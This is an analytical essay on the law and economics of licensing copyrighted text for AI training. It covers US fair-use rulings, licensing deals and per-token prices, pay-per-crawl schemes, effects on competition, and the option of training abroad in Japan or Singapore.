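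Matching Llama 2, a model from 2023, is an achievement for the Common Pile models, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a frontier model from the same kind of data. The Common Pile holds about 7.6 terabytes, or very roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering. For the 2-trillion-token run, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size that trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the Common Pile models on most tests.

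Most open licences also require credit to the author, but nobody has a dependable way to trace a model's answer back to the documents that shaped it. Programmers have argued that missing credit on code violates section 1202, which protects copyright notices. The Ninth Circuit rejected their broad reading of that section in September 2026, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). The ruling helps developers who train on open-source code, at least in the western states.

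### Old books and synthetic text

Books are easy to use once their copyright expires, as it now has in the United States for everything published before 1931. Project Gutenberg offers more than 75,000 digitised books, most of them in the public domain, and libraries have scanned many more. These books can teach a model to write long stretches of good prose, but nothing about the Second World War or the computer. Recent government documents and court decisions are also in the public domain and can fill some of that gap, though they won't teach a model how people talk now.

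Synthetic text is potentially unlimited, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use it. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it because courts haven't established whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

Ordinary copyright rules seem to favour developers who train on synthetic text. If an older model writes a new explanation of photosynthesis, the explanation doesn't copy any author's sentences, so training on it copies nothing those authors own. The exception is synthetic text containing passages the older model memorised. A developer could catch some of these by checking for matches.

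The harder issue is whether a court would let a company keep the benefit of earlier infringement. Suppose a judge found GPT-4's training unlawful after OpenAI had used GPT-4's output to train a successor. The authors could ask for a share of the successor's profits, but they would have to show that the original copying produced those profits. Universal and Sony have raised a similar complaint about Suno's v6. If courts let companies keep successors trained this way, the strictest rule on training would most burden companies that hadn't yet built a capable model.

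## The market for training licences

A developer that doesn't want to rely on fair use can buy a licence. The availability of licences can also affect a fair use defence, because a court may count lost licence fees as market harm.

Courts face what lawyers call the circularity problem when they decide whether unpaid licence fees count as market harm under the fourth fair-use factor. Suppose a novelist offers to license her book for AI training for $5,000, and a developer copies it without paying. If a court counts the missing $5,000 as harm, any owner can tip that factor in their favour by naming a price, and a critic who quotes a book could face the same argument. But if courts never count such fees, developers have little reason to pay, so few owners will sell licences, and the lack of sales will look like proof that the copying did no harm.

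### Photocopies at Texaco

The leading answer comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1994), in which 83 publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company over articles its researchers had photocopied for their files. Texaco employed several hundred scientists, so the two sides agreed to focus on one, picked at random. His files held photocopies of eight complete articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, to which Texaco subscribed.

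The publishers suing Texaco had only weak evidence of lost subscriptions. But since the late 1970s the Copyright Clearance Center had sold companies permission to photocopy, either copy by copy or through an annual licence. The Second Circuit counted the fees Texaco hadn't paid as harm to the publishers' market. Because any unpaid use could be described as a lost fee, the court counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". This excludes a fee for quoting a book in a hostile review, because authors don't normally sell that permission. The court also reasoned that copying without paying is less fair when there is an easy way to pay.

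Judge Jacobs, who later wrote the ruling against TVEyes, dissented. He pointed out that the majority was rejecting Texaco's defence because of a market in photocopying licences, but that a real market would form only if courts rejected the defence. Texaco then settled for a seven-figure sum and took out a licence from the Center, so the ruling helped to create the licensing market that the majority had cited.

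The phrase "likely to be developed" only partly solves the problem, because whether a market develops depends on how courts rule. The Second Circuit later avoided this difficulty by looking at the copier's purpose first. In *Bill Graham Archives* (2006), a publisher printed small reproductions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The posters' owner sold licences for such uses, but the court held that an owner can't take over a transformative market by selling licences in it. Federal courts in New York therefore count lost licence fees against fair use only if the copying wasn't transformative.

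### How the AI courts answered

The courts in *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* reached different conclusions about lost licence fees, but each conclusion followed from the court's earlier finding on the purpose of the copying.

| Ruling | Transformative? | Did lost training fees count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court (2025) | No | Yes | Ross hadn't disproved a potential market for legal training data |
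| *Ross*, Third Circuit (2026) | No | Yes | The market for headnotes as training text was developing quickly |
| *Bartz* (2025) | Yes | No | The Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to this market |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | Yes | No | Counting the fees would decide every case for the owner |

The evidence of a market in *Ross* was thin. Thomson Reuters's expert, James Malackowski, testified that a potential market existed for legal AI training data, and Ross asked the court to exclude his testimony as having no factual basis. Judge Bibas, ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, refused. He noted that Malackowski relied on another expert's testimony, documents about Westlaw's and Ross's own use of such data, and the growing market for legal AI tools, but none of this was a sale of headnotes to an AI developer.

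On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that a market existed because Ross had paid a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused to license its content. Ross replied that nobody else had ever used headnotes for AI, according to Sterne Kessler. The Third Circuit noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on its headnotes, and it held that the absence of licences to outsiders didn't disprove a market, as Mills reported. This holding is more generous to owners than *Texaco*, where a clearing house already offered licences.

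*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), filed by fifteen law professors, had defended that result in advance. It argues that counting lost licence fees isn't circular when a "vibrant and rapidly developing market" exists, and that an owner may refuse to license a competitor without giving up its claim. The point about refusal is persuasive, because a company that keeps a market for itself can still lose it to a copier. The point about the market is weaker because it concerns AI training in general, and a novelist's ability to sell a licence is little evidence of demand for headnotes.

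Record companies want Judge Lee to accept a similar argument in *Concord v. Anthropic*. In its *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the RIAA, the industry's trade association, contends that a workable market for music training licences already exists and removes "the danger of circularity". Such a market would answer Judge Jacobs's objection in *Texaco* but not Judge Chhabria's, because he would disregard the fees for a transformative use however many licences the labels had sold.

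The Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report. It would count lost fees where licences for a type of work are available or likely to become feasible. Where they are not, the fourth factor could favour the developer. Lost fees could therefore count when a developer copies a record label's recordings but not when it copies a blogger's posts.

### What the deals buy

In his brief to Judge Stein, Sag argues that licences granting access or avoiding litigation don't establish a broader market for training rights. Testing that claim requires looking at what developers received for their money.

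The Associated Press made the first big news deal in July 2023, licensing part of its text archive to OpenAI on undisclosed terms. Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, News Corp, Condé Nast and Hearst followed. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Sag puts the combined value of the deals in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but doubts that any of them exists purely to clear copyright for training. Most contracts are private, and the prices below, except for the *Bartz* settlement, come from press reports.

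| Deal | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | Live access to users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | Articles, including paywalled ones, and their display in ChatGPT | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | Training on selected non-fiction books for three years | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
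| Amazon and the *New York Times*, May 2025 | Summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, and training | $20–25 million a year |
| Anthropic and authors, August 2025 | Release from claims over past copying | $1.5 billion, about $3,100 a book |
| Perplexity and Getty Images, October 2025 | Display of photographs in search answers | Undisclosed |

Only the HarperCollins deal is close to a pure training licence. Reddit can't sue for copyright infringement over its users' posts, because the users keep the copyright and give the site only a non-exclusive licence. Google and OpenAI are paying Reddit for a reliable feed, and perhaps also to avoid a suit for breach of its terms. Scraping is a poor substitute because a scraper can stop working whenever a site changes its layout.

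News deals are mostly for retrieval. When Sag asked Claude about a recent ruling against Google, Claude drew on about a dozen news sources. He thinks such answers quote or closely paraphrase often enough to justify buying a licence. He considers training fair use but doesn't extend that view to everything a chatbot does with current news.

Academic publishers have disclosed more about their AI licensing than most rightsholders. Wiley reported $40 million in revenue from AI licences in its fiscal year to April 2025, up from $23 million the year before. These sales to developers are evidence of a market, but it is still small and concentrated among owners of large catalogues. A consultant with more than twenty years in content licensing, who blogs as posth, says developers have very little budget for licences and many rightsholders have never received a concrete offer.

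### What a token costs

The *Bartz* settlement gives the best-known price in this market. It pays owners about $3,100 for each listed book, or about 2.4 cents a token for a book of 130,000 tokens. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would have cost about $360 billion. Meta's lowest forecast for its generative AI revenue over ten years was $460 billion.

No developer will pay that, and there are several reasons why the *Bartz* rate can't become a general price:

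- Anthropic paid to end a piracy claim, not to license future training.
- The price reflected the threat of statutory damages, which the owners of most web pages can't claim.
- Under Alsup's ruling a developer can buy a used book and scan it. At $10 a copy, that is less than a hundredth of a cent per token.
- A single web page adds almost nothing to a model. Readers value a published book separately, and so may its buyers.

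Prices in other deals vary widely. HarperCollins's $5,000 comes to nearly 4 cents a token and covers only three years. Sag estimates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 47 million a year. If Amazon is paying $20 million to $25 million a year, it pays between 40 and 55 cents for each new token, about twenty times the *Bartz* rate. But Amazon also wants current news and gets the right to show the paper's work to customers, so the fee isn't a price for training text alone.

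At the other extreme, Google's $60 million a year for Reddit's content is about a third of a cent per post or comment. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it held more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments.

If a developer divided $1.5 billion, the whole *Bartz* settlement, evenly over 15 trillion tokens, ordinary writers would receive $13 for a book and 10 cents for a blog post of 1,000 tokens. Sending the blogger's payment might cost more than the payment itself.

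### Collective licences and payment per crawl

Collective licensing is meant to solve the problem of small payments. Many American songwriters belong to a collecting society called ASCAP, and a radio station that buys ASCAP's blanket licence can play any song in the repertoire without asking each songwriter.

The Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences were decisive in *Texaco*, has extended its annual licence to AI. The licence covers companies' use of articles in their internal systems, which is very different from training a model for the public. Sag questions whether copyright owners have authorised the Center to license their works for AI.

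Dividing licence fees is harder than collecting them. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, has records of which songs stations play, and it doesn't pay out amounts below $1 by direct deposit or $100 by cheque. A similar society for language models would have no such records, so Sag expects it would have to split its income equally among everyone who ever posted anything, and would end up paying only the large owners who already have deals. He compares this arrangement to a tax or the sale of indulgences.

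A newer approach charges for each visit, so nobody has to measure influence. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. It works like this:

1. The site owner sets a price for each page request.
2. When an AI crawler asks for a page without agreeing to pay, the server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price.
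3. The crawler can repeat the request with a message accepting the price.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

If every web page held 1,000 tokens and cost a tenth of a cent to access, a 15-trillion-token corpus would cost $15 million. That weakens the claim that paying for access at web scale is unworkable. But the money would go to the site's operator, who may not be the author. A developer could also get the same page free from an old archive such as Common Crawl.

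Really Simple Licensing, a machine-readable standard that Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others launched in September 2025, lets a site link to its licence terms from its robots.txt file. The terms can require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. More than 1,500 media organisations and other companies had endorsed the standard by December 2025. At launch, no major AI developer had promised to pay under it, and crawlers can ignore the terms just as they can ignore the rest of robots.txt.

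So far, there is much clearer evidence of sites blocking AI crawlers than of sites being paid by them. Cloudflare said that more than a million customers had chosen its setting for blocking AI crawlers by the time it launched pay per crawl. Blocking still helps sites that want to sell access, because they can't charge for pages that crawlers can copy for free.

### Can licensing reach the whole web?

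Sag argues that licensing can't supply the text needed to train a general model. A developer can negotiate with a magazine group but not with tens of thousands of its contributors, let alone everyone who posts online. The few owners large enough to negotiate with don't have enough text, as his estimate for the *New York Times* shows, and what they have is too uniform. No one manages the rights to most works. In his commentary on the Justice Department's statement, Sag accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as ASCAP shows, but says it can't work for billions.

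The Justice Department opposed requiring licences but said in a footnote that it took "no position" on whether a licensing system was feasible (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

The Copyright Alliance told Judge Stein that "robust" markets for training licences exist, and cited deals as recent as Princeton University Press's August 2026 partnership with Cashmere, an AI licensing company. Its list includes the three major record companies' deals with the music start-up Klay, which concern training, and Getty's deal with Perplexity, which concerns display. The list supports the claim that large owners can sell several kinds of AI licence, but it doesn't answer Sag's argument about everyone else.

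The Creative Artists Agency's joint brief called training licences workable, according to Hendrix. The agency negotiates permissions for actors and directors, so it knows how to arrange them for large numbers of people. It also stands to earn commission on training licences.

A better reply separates professional work from the rest of the web. Matthew Stratton, who worked on the subject at the Association of American Publishers, does this in an article for the Columbia symposium *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*. He accepts that licensing every amateur page is a fair concern, but says it has no bearing on books and newspapers, which require a manageable number of licences that developers can afford. The *Bartz* list supports his argument, since its books would make up only a small fraction of a corpus like Llama 3's, and Anthropic found the money to settle.

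Sag shows that nobody could build a frontier model entirely from licensed and public-domain text, while Stratton shows that a developer could pay for the professionally written part. A court following the Copyright Office's approach could accept both points, requiring licences for novels but excusing the copying of forum posts. Sag would still object that copyright owners can't control a transformative market, however easy it is to license their work, and *Bill Graham Archives* supports him in the Second Circuit. But he concedes that the impossibility of licensing doesn't settle whether training should be fair use.

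### Bargaining under each outcome

If courts ruled that training is fair use whatever the source, the price of a pure training licence for published text would fall close to zero. HarperCollins couldn't expect another $5,000 a title for books that anyone could copy for training without paying. Labs would still pay for live feeds such as Reddit's, paywalled archives, unpublished material, and the right to display articles and photographs in answers. The Times–Amazon deal would probably shrink but continue, because much of its value lies in display. Owners whose text a model repeats could still sell a release from claims over that output.

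If fair use required only that developers obtain their copies lawfully, publishers would be selling them copies rather than training licences. The price of a second-hand book would limit what publishers could charge, although developers might pay more for clean digital files that they don't have to scan. Publishers would also have a strong reason to sell e-books only under contracts that forbid training.

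A rule that depended on proof of harm would favour owners with good sales records or active licensing programmes. It would also affect how both sides write their contracts. Each training licence OpenAI signs with one newspaper helps the next newspaper prove that a market exists, so OpenAI would rather call the deal a partnership for access and display, while the newspaper would want the word "training" in it. Judges should therefore be careful with the labels on these agreements, including existing ones, since companies signed most of them while the lawsuits were under way.

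If training were generally not fair use, copyright owners could demand the most, but many would have no practical way to collect. Large publishers and record companies would sell quickly, and some would hold out for more. Developers could use openly licensed and synthetic text instead, which would limit the price of any single catalogue. For ordinary web pages, developers would press Congress for a compulsory licence, under which the law permits the use and sets a fee.

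Some owners won't sell under any of these rules, as Ross found when it approached Thomson Reuters.

### Congress and the White House

The White House has opposed mandatory licences. In July 2025 President Trump said, "You can't be expected to have a successful AI program" while paying for every article and book (quoted in Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). In its March 2026 legislative framework, the administration took the position that training on copyrighted material doesn't violate copyright law, but left the dispute to the courts.

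The same framework suggested that Congress consider letting owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law. Publishers who jointly set a price now risk a price-fixing case, and ASCAP has operated under an antitrust settlement since 1941. However, the framework added that the legislation should not say when a licence is required. Owners could then form a licensing society, but if courts ruled for OpenAI on training, it could sell little besides access and display rights.

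Two Senate bills from July 2025 would give copyright owners more leverage. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. That would make a licence necessary even if training were fair use. The TRAIN Act, from Peter Welch and others, would let an owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work obtain a subpoena for the records. It wouldn't require developers to pay, but it would help owners find out which ones to ask for payment. Neither bill has become law.

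The Copyright Office recommended in 2025 that the government let the licensing market develop without intervention for now. If the market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office suggested considering extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society may license the works of owners who never joined unless they opt out. That could cover some authors whom developers could not find. The scheme would still need a way to divide the money, including a way to value works such as blog posts.

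## Which AI developers gain and which lose

The Department of Justice told Judge Stein that if courts required developers to license their training text, only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay. It warned of an "oligopoly on LLM training" in which licence fees would mainly subsidise old media companies.

Both sides say they are protecting smaller companies from bigger ones. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, filed a brief for the plaintiffs, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined another, according to Hendrix. OpenAI's supporters include Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI.

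### What a newcomer would pay

A licence fee is usually a fixed cost. A developer that pays $5,000 to train on a book pays the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so a large company pays less per customer.

Anthropic's settlement shows how much the burden of a copyright settlement depends on the developer's size. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue of $1.4 billion that quarter. A year later its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), and the settlement equalled about eight days of sales. By comparison, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, received $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia in 2025 to build models for scientists.

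The cost of entry varies enormously with the rule a court adopts. The table prices the 482,460 books on the *Bartz* list.

| Rule | Cost of the books | Compared with the $152 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use whatever the source | Almost nothing | Negligible |
| Fair use if the developer buys its copies | About $5 million at $10 a used book, plus scanning | 3% |
| A licence for every book at HarperCollins's price | About $2.4 billion for three years | 16 times as much |

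The department's argument is strong against the last rule and weak against the second. Even under the last rule, a newcomer could train without most modern books, as the Common Pile team did, but its model would probably write worse prose.

The argument also assumes that developers would pay in advance. Radio stations generally pay ASCAP a share of their revenue. ASCAP's antitrust settlement requires it to license any station that applies, and a judge sets the price if the two can't agree. A start-up licensing text on those terms would pay little until it had customers. Nobody has built such a system for text, but some developers want licensing. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, whose members include AI developers, supported Thomson Reuters against Ross.

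Ross is the obvious example of a small company that copyright destroyed, though it attributed its closure to the cost of the lawsuit, not the price of a licence. It shut down more than five years before the Third Circuit ruled. A richer copyright owner can therefore defeat a start-up before any court decides who is right, and a clear rule in either direction would reduce that danger. But Ross did have an alternative, which was to commission its own legal questions.

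University researchers also train on unlicensed text. An MIT working group (2026) said that training directly on scholarly articles was perhaps the more common of the two uses it discussed. Few academic labs could pay publishers' prices, but a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't automatically apply to them, because nonprofit research has a stronger claim to fair use than a commercial product.

### Free text and expensive computers

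If every developer could copy text for free, they would compete on other resources, such as computing power, and the largest companies have more of those. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune. Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities released in 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of public text, excluding websites that had opted out. Its builders didn't pay publishers for that text, but they still needed a national supercomputer to process it.

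Large companies can also collect text more easily. A newspaper can block a start-up's crawler without losing anything, but it would lose readers if it blocked Google's search crawler. The Open Markets Institute argues in *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* that Google is carrying its power over search into AI. In *The Corner Newsletter* (2025), the institute presented copyright as a defence against Big Tech's use of other people's work to speed up its AI development.

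Free copying may also weaken publishers, who compete with chatbots for readers. Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the Association of American Publishers and its allies told Stein that broad fair use moves value from authors and publishers to industries that didn't pay to produce the works. The evidence of actual damage weakened in October, when Stein struck from the record a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of not disclosing a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs didn't oppose OpenAI's request to remove the study.

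The department claims that licences would enrich big publishers at the expense of small ones, because the older outlets have published more. It adds that independent writers can use AI to compete, for instance by generating a picture instead of hiring a photographer. R Street Institute's *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026) also warned that a win for the *Times* could hurt local news. But America's Newspapers, a trade group with many local papers among its members, backed the plaintiffs. Small publishers could expect only small licence fees, but a ruling for OpenAI would leave them with even less to sell.

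### What the economic models can show

OpenAI's selection of supportive briefs includes one by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, according to Rijo. His economics give OpenAI only partial support. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a market with many creators and one AI company:

1. The government chooses a copyright rule.
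2. Each creator decides how good to make its work, and the AI company decides how good to make its product. Training on the creators' work lowers the company's costs.
3. Everyone learns how badly the AI has hurt each creator. Gans measures this as leakage, the probability that a user can get the creator's work, or an imitation of it, from the AI without buying the original.
4. The creators and the AI company set prices, and people buy.

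Gans assumes there is too much text for anyone to negotiate licences, so under full copyright the threat of damages stops the AI company from training on any of the creators' work. Without copyright, the company trains on everything, but creators expect to lose sales and put less effort into their work.

With some simple formulas for costs and demand, Gans finds that free training leaves society better off when γ > E²/(2(1 − E)). Here E is the average leakage, and γ measures how much good training text reduces the AI company's costs. Putting numbers into his formulas gives these thresholds:

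| Average leakage (E) | γ must exceed | Cost saving at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 7% |

The thresholds are low partly because of the formulas Gans chose, so they aren't estimates for real companies. A judge also can't determine E from the small share of ChatGPT conversations that repeat a book, because Gans also counts imitations.

Gans prefers a third rule, under which the AI company may train on everything but must later pay lost profits to any creator whose harm passes a set threshold. This preserves more of creators' incentive to do good work while still letting the company train on their work. In the model, this rule is always better than having no copyright. It is also better than full copyright if the threshold is close to zero and the payments don't bankrupt the company.

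Damages based on lost profits would rise with the harm a product did, which would usually be small while it had few users. The statutory damages OpenAI faces now depend instead on the number of works a company copied, so a start-up with ten customers that copied all of Books3 would face the same range of awards as OpenAI. Newcomers should therefore prefer lost-profits damages, but the model can't show how copyright affects competition among AI companies because it includes only one.

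The ban on negotiation is another limit. The preceding deals show that large publishers do sell licences, and Gans acknowledges that copyright protection can be desirable when the two sides can bargain. In a shorter essay, *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, Gans also concedes that nobody could measure lost profits perfectly and that smaller creators might still struggle to collect.

Stiglitz worries more about what happens to information. In *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (2025), he and Ventura-Bolet model news producers who earn money when people visit them. AI can pass on news efficiently while taking away those visits. In their model, the amount of truthful news may fall and the share of misinformation may rise without adequate regulation, including protection for intellectual property. This is a good argument for charging for retrieval,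 which replaces a visit to a news site, but a weaker one for charging for training on a newspaper's old articles, which few people were visiting.

### Data that rivals can't copy

Some companies already own, or have permission to use, a great deal of text and video.

| Company | What it controls | Position of rival developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube, and its scans of library books | They face lawsuits for downloading YouTube videos, and the scans are private |
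| Meta | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Meta's terms forbid automated collection without permission |
| X | Posts on X, which merged with the AI company xAI in 2025 | X's developer terms forbid using posts to train large models |
| Reddit | Its users' posts and comments | Google and OpenAI pay for access, and Reddit has sued Anthropic and Perplexity |

People who post on Google's or Meta's sites give the company a licence to use what they post. A company that relies on that licence doesn't need fair use, except for material its users had no right to upload. The strictest rule on training would therefore help Google and Meta against Anthropic, which has no comparable site. This advantage is a better reason to fear an oligopoly than the price of licences, because a newcomer can raise money for licences more easily than it can build another YouTube.

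A fair use ruling wouldn't open those sites, though. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, complain that powerful technology companies are locking up data through exclusive agreements. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two groups that want to protect fair use, and Public Knowledge filed a brief for OpenAI. They also say website operators have responded to AI companies by blocking crawlers, suing and demanding licences, so less information is openly available.

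Fair use gives AI developers some protection against exclusive deals for books. If a publisher sold OpenAI the sole right to train on its catalogue, a rival could still buy the printed books and scan them, which it couldn't do if training required permission. For websites behind a login, fair use may make it harder for rivals to get access. Anyone with access could lawfully train on the pages, so the owner would have a reason to admit very few buyers and charge each of them more. Reddit's deals are not exclusive, since it has sold access to two competing AI developers.

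### The advantage of having copied early

Anthropic downloaded pirated books in 2021 and 2022, agreed to pay for them in 2025 and will finish paying in 2027. Its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year after the settlement. Its models may well have improved without those files, but judges still have not settled the rules that a more cautious company would have waited for.

If courts follow Judge Alsup, a newcomer can catch up on books cheaply by buying and scanning second-hand copies. This also avoids the kind of piracy claims that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Web pages are harder to get, because many sites began blocking AI crawlers in 2023. A lab that kept its own crawl from 2022 has pages that a newcomer that respects robots.txt can't collect today, though some of them may be in Common Crawl's old archives.

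Established labs can also train new models on the output of old ones. Their customers provide money and examples of what people want from a chatbot. Suno had already built a popular product from unlicensed recordings when it signed its licence with Warner, and a new music company would have to negotiate without such a product. Copyright owners normally have only three years to sue for a share of the profits from early copying.

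### Why open models carry more risk

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. OpenAI can add a filter when someone finds that ChatGPT repeats a novel, whereas Meta can't add one to copies of Llama on other people's computers. If the model has memorised the novel, the people who download it may be liable too.

Open models also give plaintiffs better evidence. The method Cooper and colleagues used on Llama needs published weights, and to test a closed model, outsiders may have to get past its safeguards. Publishing the training data helps plaintiffs further, as it did with Books3. If a closed lab discloses little, authors can spend years finding out what it copied.

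Licensing also works poorly for open models. Developers cannot collect a fee per answer when people run the model on their own machines, and music companies that insisted on Udio's walled garden are unlikely to let a developer give a music model away. If training required licences, a university could still publish models trained on openly licensed text, but it would have trouble publishing one trained on bestsellers. The oligopoly argument is therefore strongest for open models, though they make up only part of the market the department discussed.

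### Training in Japan or Singapore

A developer that lost a copyright case in the United States could train its models in another country. Copying on a server in Tokyo falls under Japanese law, and several countries permit more copying than the EU does.

| Place | May a company train without a licence? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, under Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act | The use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests |
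| Singapore | Yes, under section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 | The developer needs lawful access and may not use the copies for anything else |
| EU | Yes, under Article 4 of the 2019 directive | Owners can opt out, and the developer needs lawful access |
| China | No express exception | Rules from 2023 tell AI providers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property |

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work for purposes such as data analysis, when they don't aim to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The exception resembles Matthew Sag's theory of non-expressive use and has a similar weakness. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 that it may not cover training intended to make a model reproduce the expression in particular works. The agency also said that copying a database sold for data analysis could unreasonably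 harm the copyright owner. These views don't bind Japanese courts.

Singapore's law goes further against owners in one respect, because a contract can't override its exception for computational analysis. A publisher there can't enforce e-book terms that forbid such analysis. But a developer that gets around a paywall doesn't have the lawful access the exception requires, and one that knowingly takes books from a pirate site would have difficulty relying on it.

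Moving training abroad would only partly help. If engineers first collected the text in Virginia, those copies would still fall under US law. US law would also cover ChatGPT's answers to American users and the articles it retrieves for them. Bringing a model that had memorised a novel back to the United States might also infringe copyright, although no US court has decided that. European regulators may still expect a company selling in the EU to respect copyright opt-outs, depending on how much force Recital 106 of the EU AI Act has.

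Still, the option of training abroad weakens the claim that a strict American ruling would end American leadership in AI. Cloud companies rent out computers in Tokyo and Singapore, so even a start-up could train there. The United States would probably lose some data centres while its companies kept training. Start-ups would find the move harder than Google would, since they would need foreign lawyers and enough local computing power for a large training run.

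### Chinese competitors

The Justice Department says that requiring licences would put American companies behind rivals in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property. Ross had already made a similar argument in March 2026, when it told the Third Circuit that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The court ruled against Ross six months later.

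AI developers in China risk much smaller damages for copyright infringement than their American competitors, though China's written law isn't especially generous to them. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a company liable because its image service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. An American developer could owe $150,000 for a single book. The Guangzhou case concerned outputs rather than training, but a developer facing awards that small has little reason to pay for licences.

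Copyright can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with American labs, which were also training on unlicensed text at the time, though people often cite the company as evidence that American developers can't compete under any restrictions. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* describes how the small Chinese start-up matched leading American chatbots around the end of 2024, reportedly with a fraction of the specialised chips, although sceptics such as Elon Musk doubted its account. DeepSeek credited engineering techniques, such as better communication between chips and ways of saving memory.

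The competitiveness argument is strong against a rule that would make every American developer license nearly all modern text or face statutory damages. A Chinese lab could train on the open web while an American one tried to find the owners of billions of pages. The argument is very weak against a rule that developers must buy their books, since a few million dollars won't decide who leads in AI. Its strength against requiring licenses for professional writing is somewhere in between. OpenAI could probably absorb the cost, but an American university releasing an open model would have to compete with Chinese open models whose developers hadn't paid.

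The government can also meet its own needs without changing the rule for everyone, because Section 1498 of Title 28 lets it authorise a contractor to copy protected works for the United States. The owner can then seek compensation only from the government. In its statement to Stein, the department said that the government authorised none of the copying in these cases.
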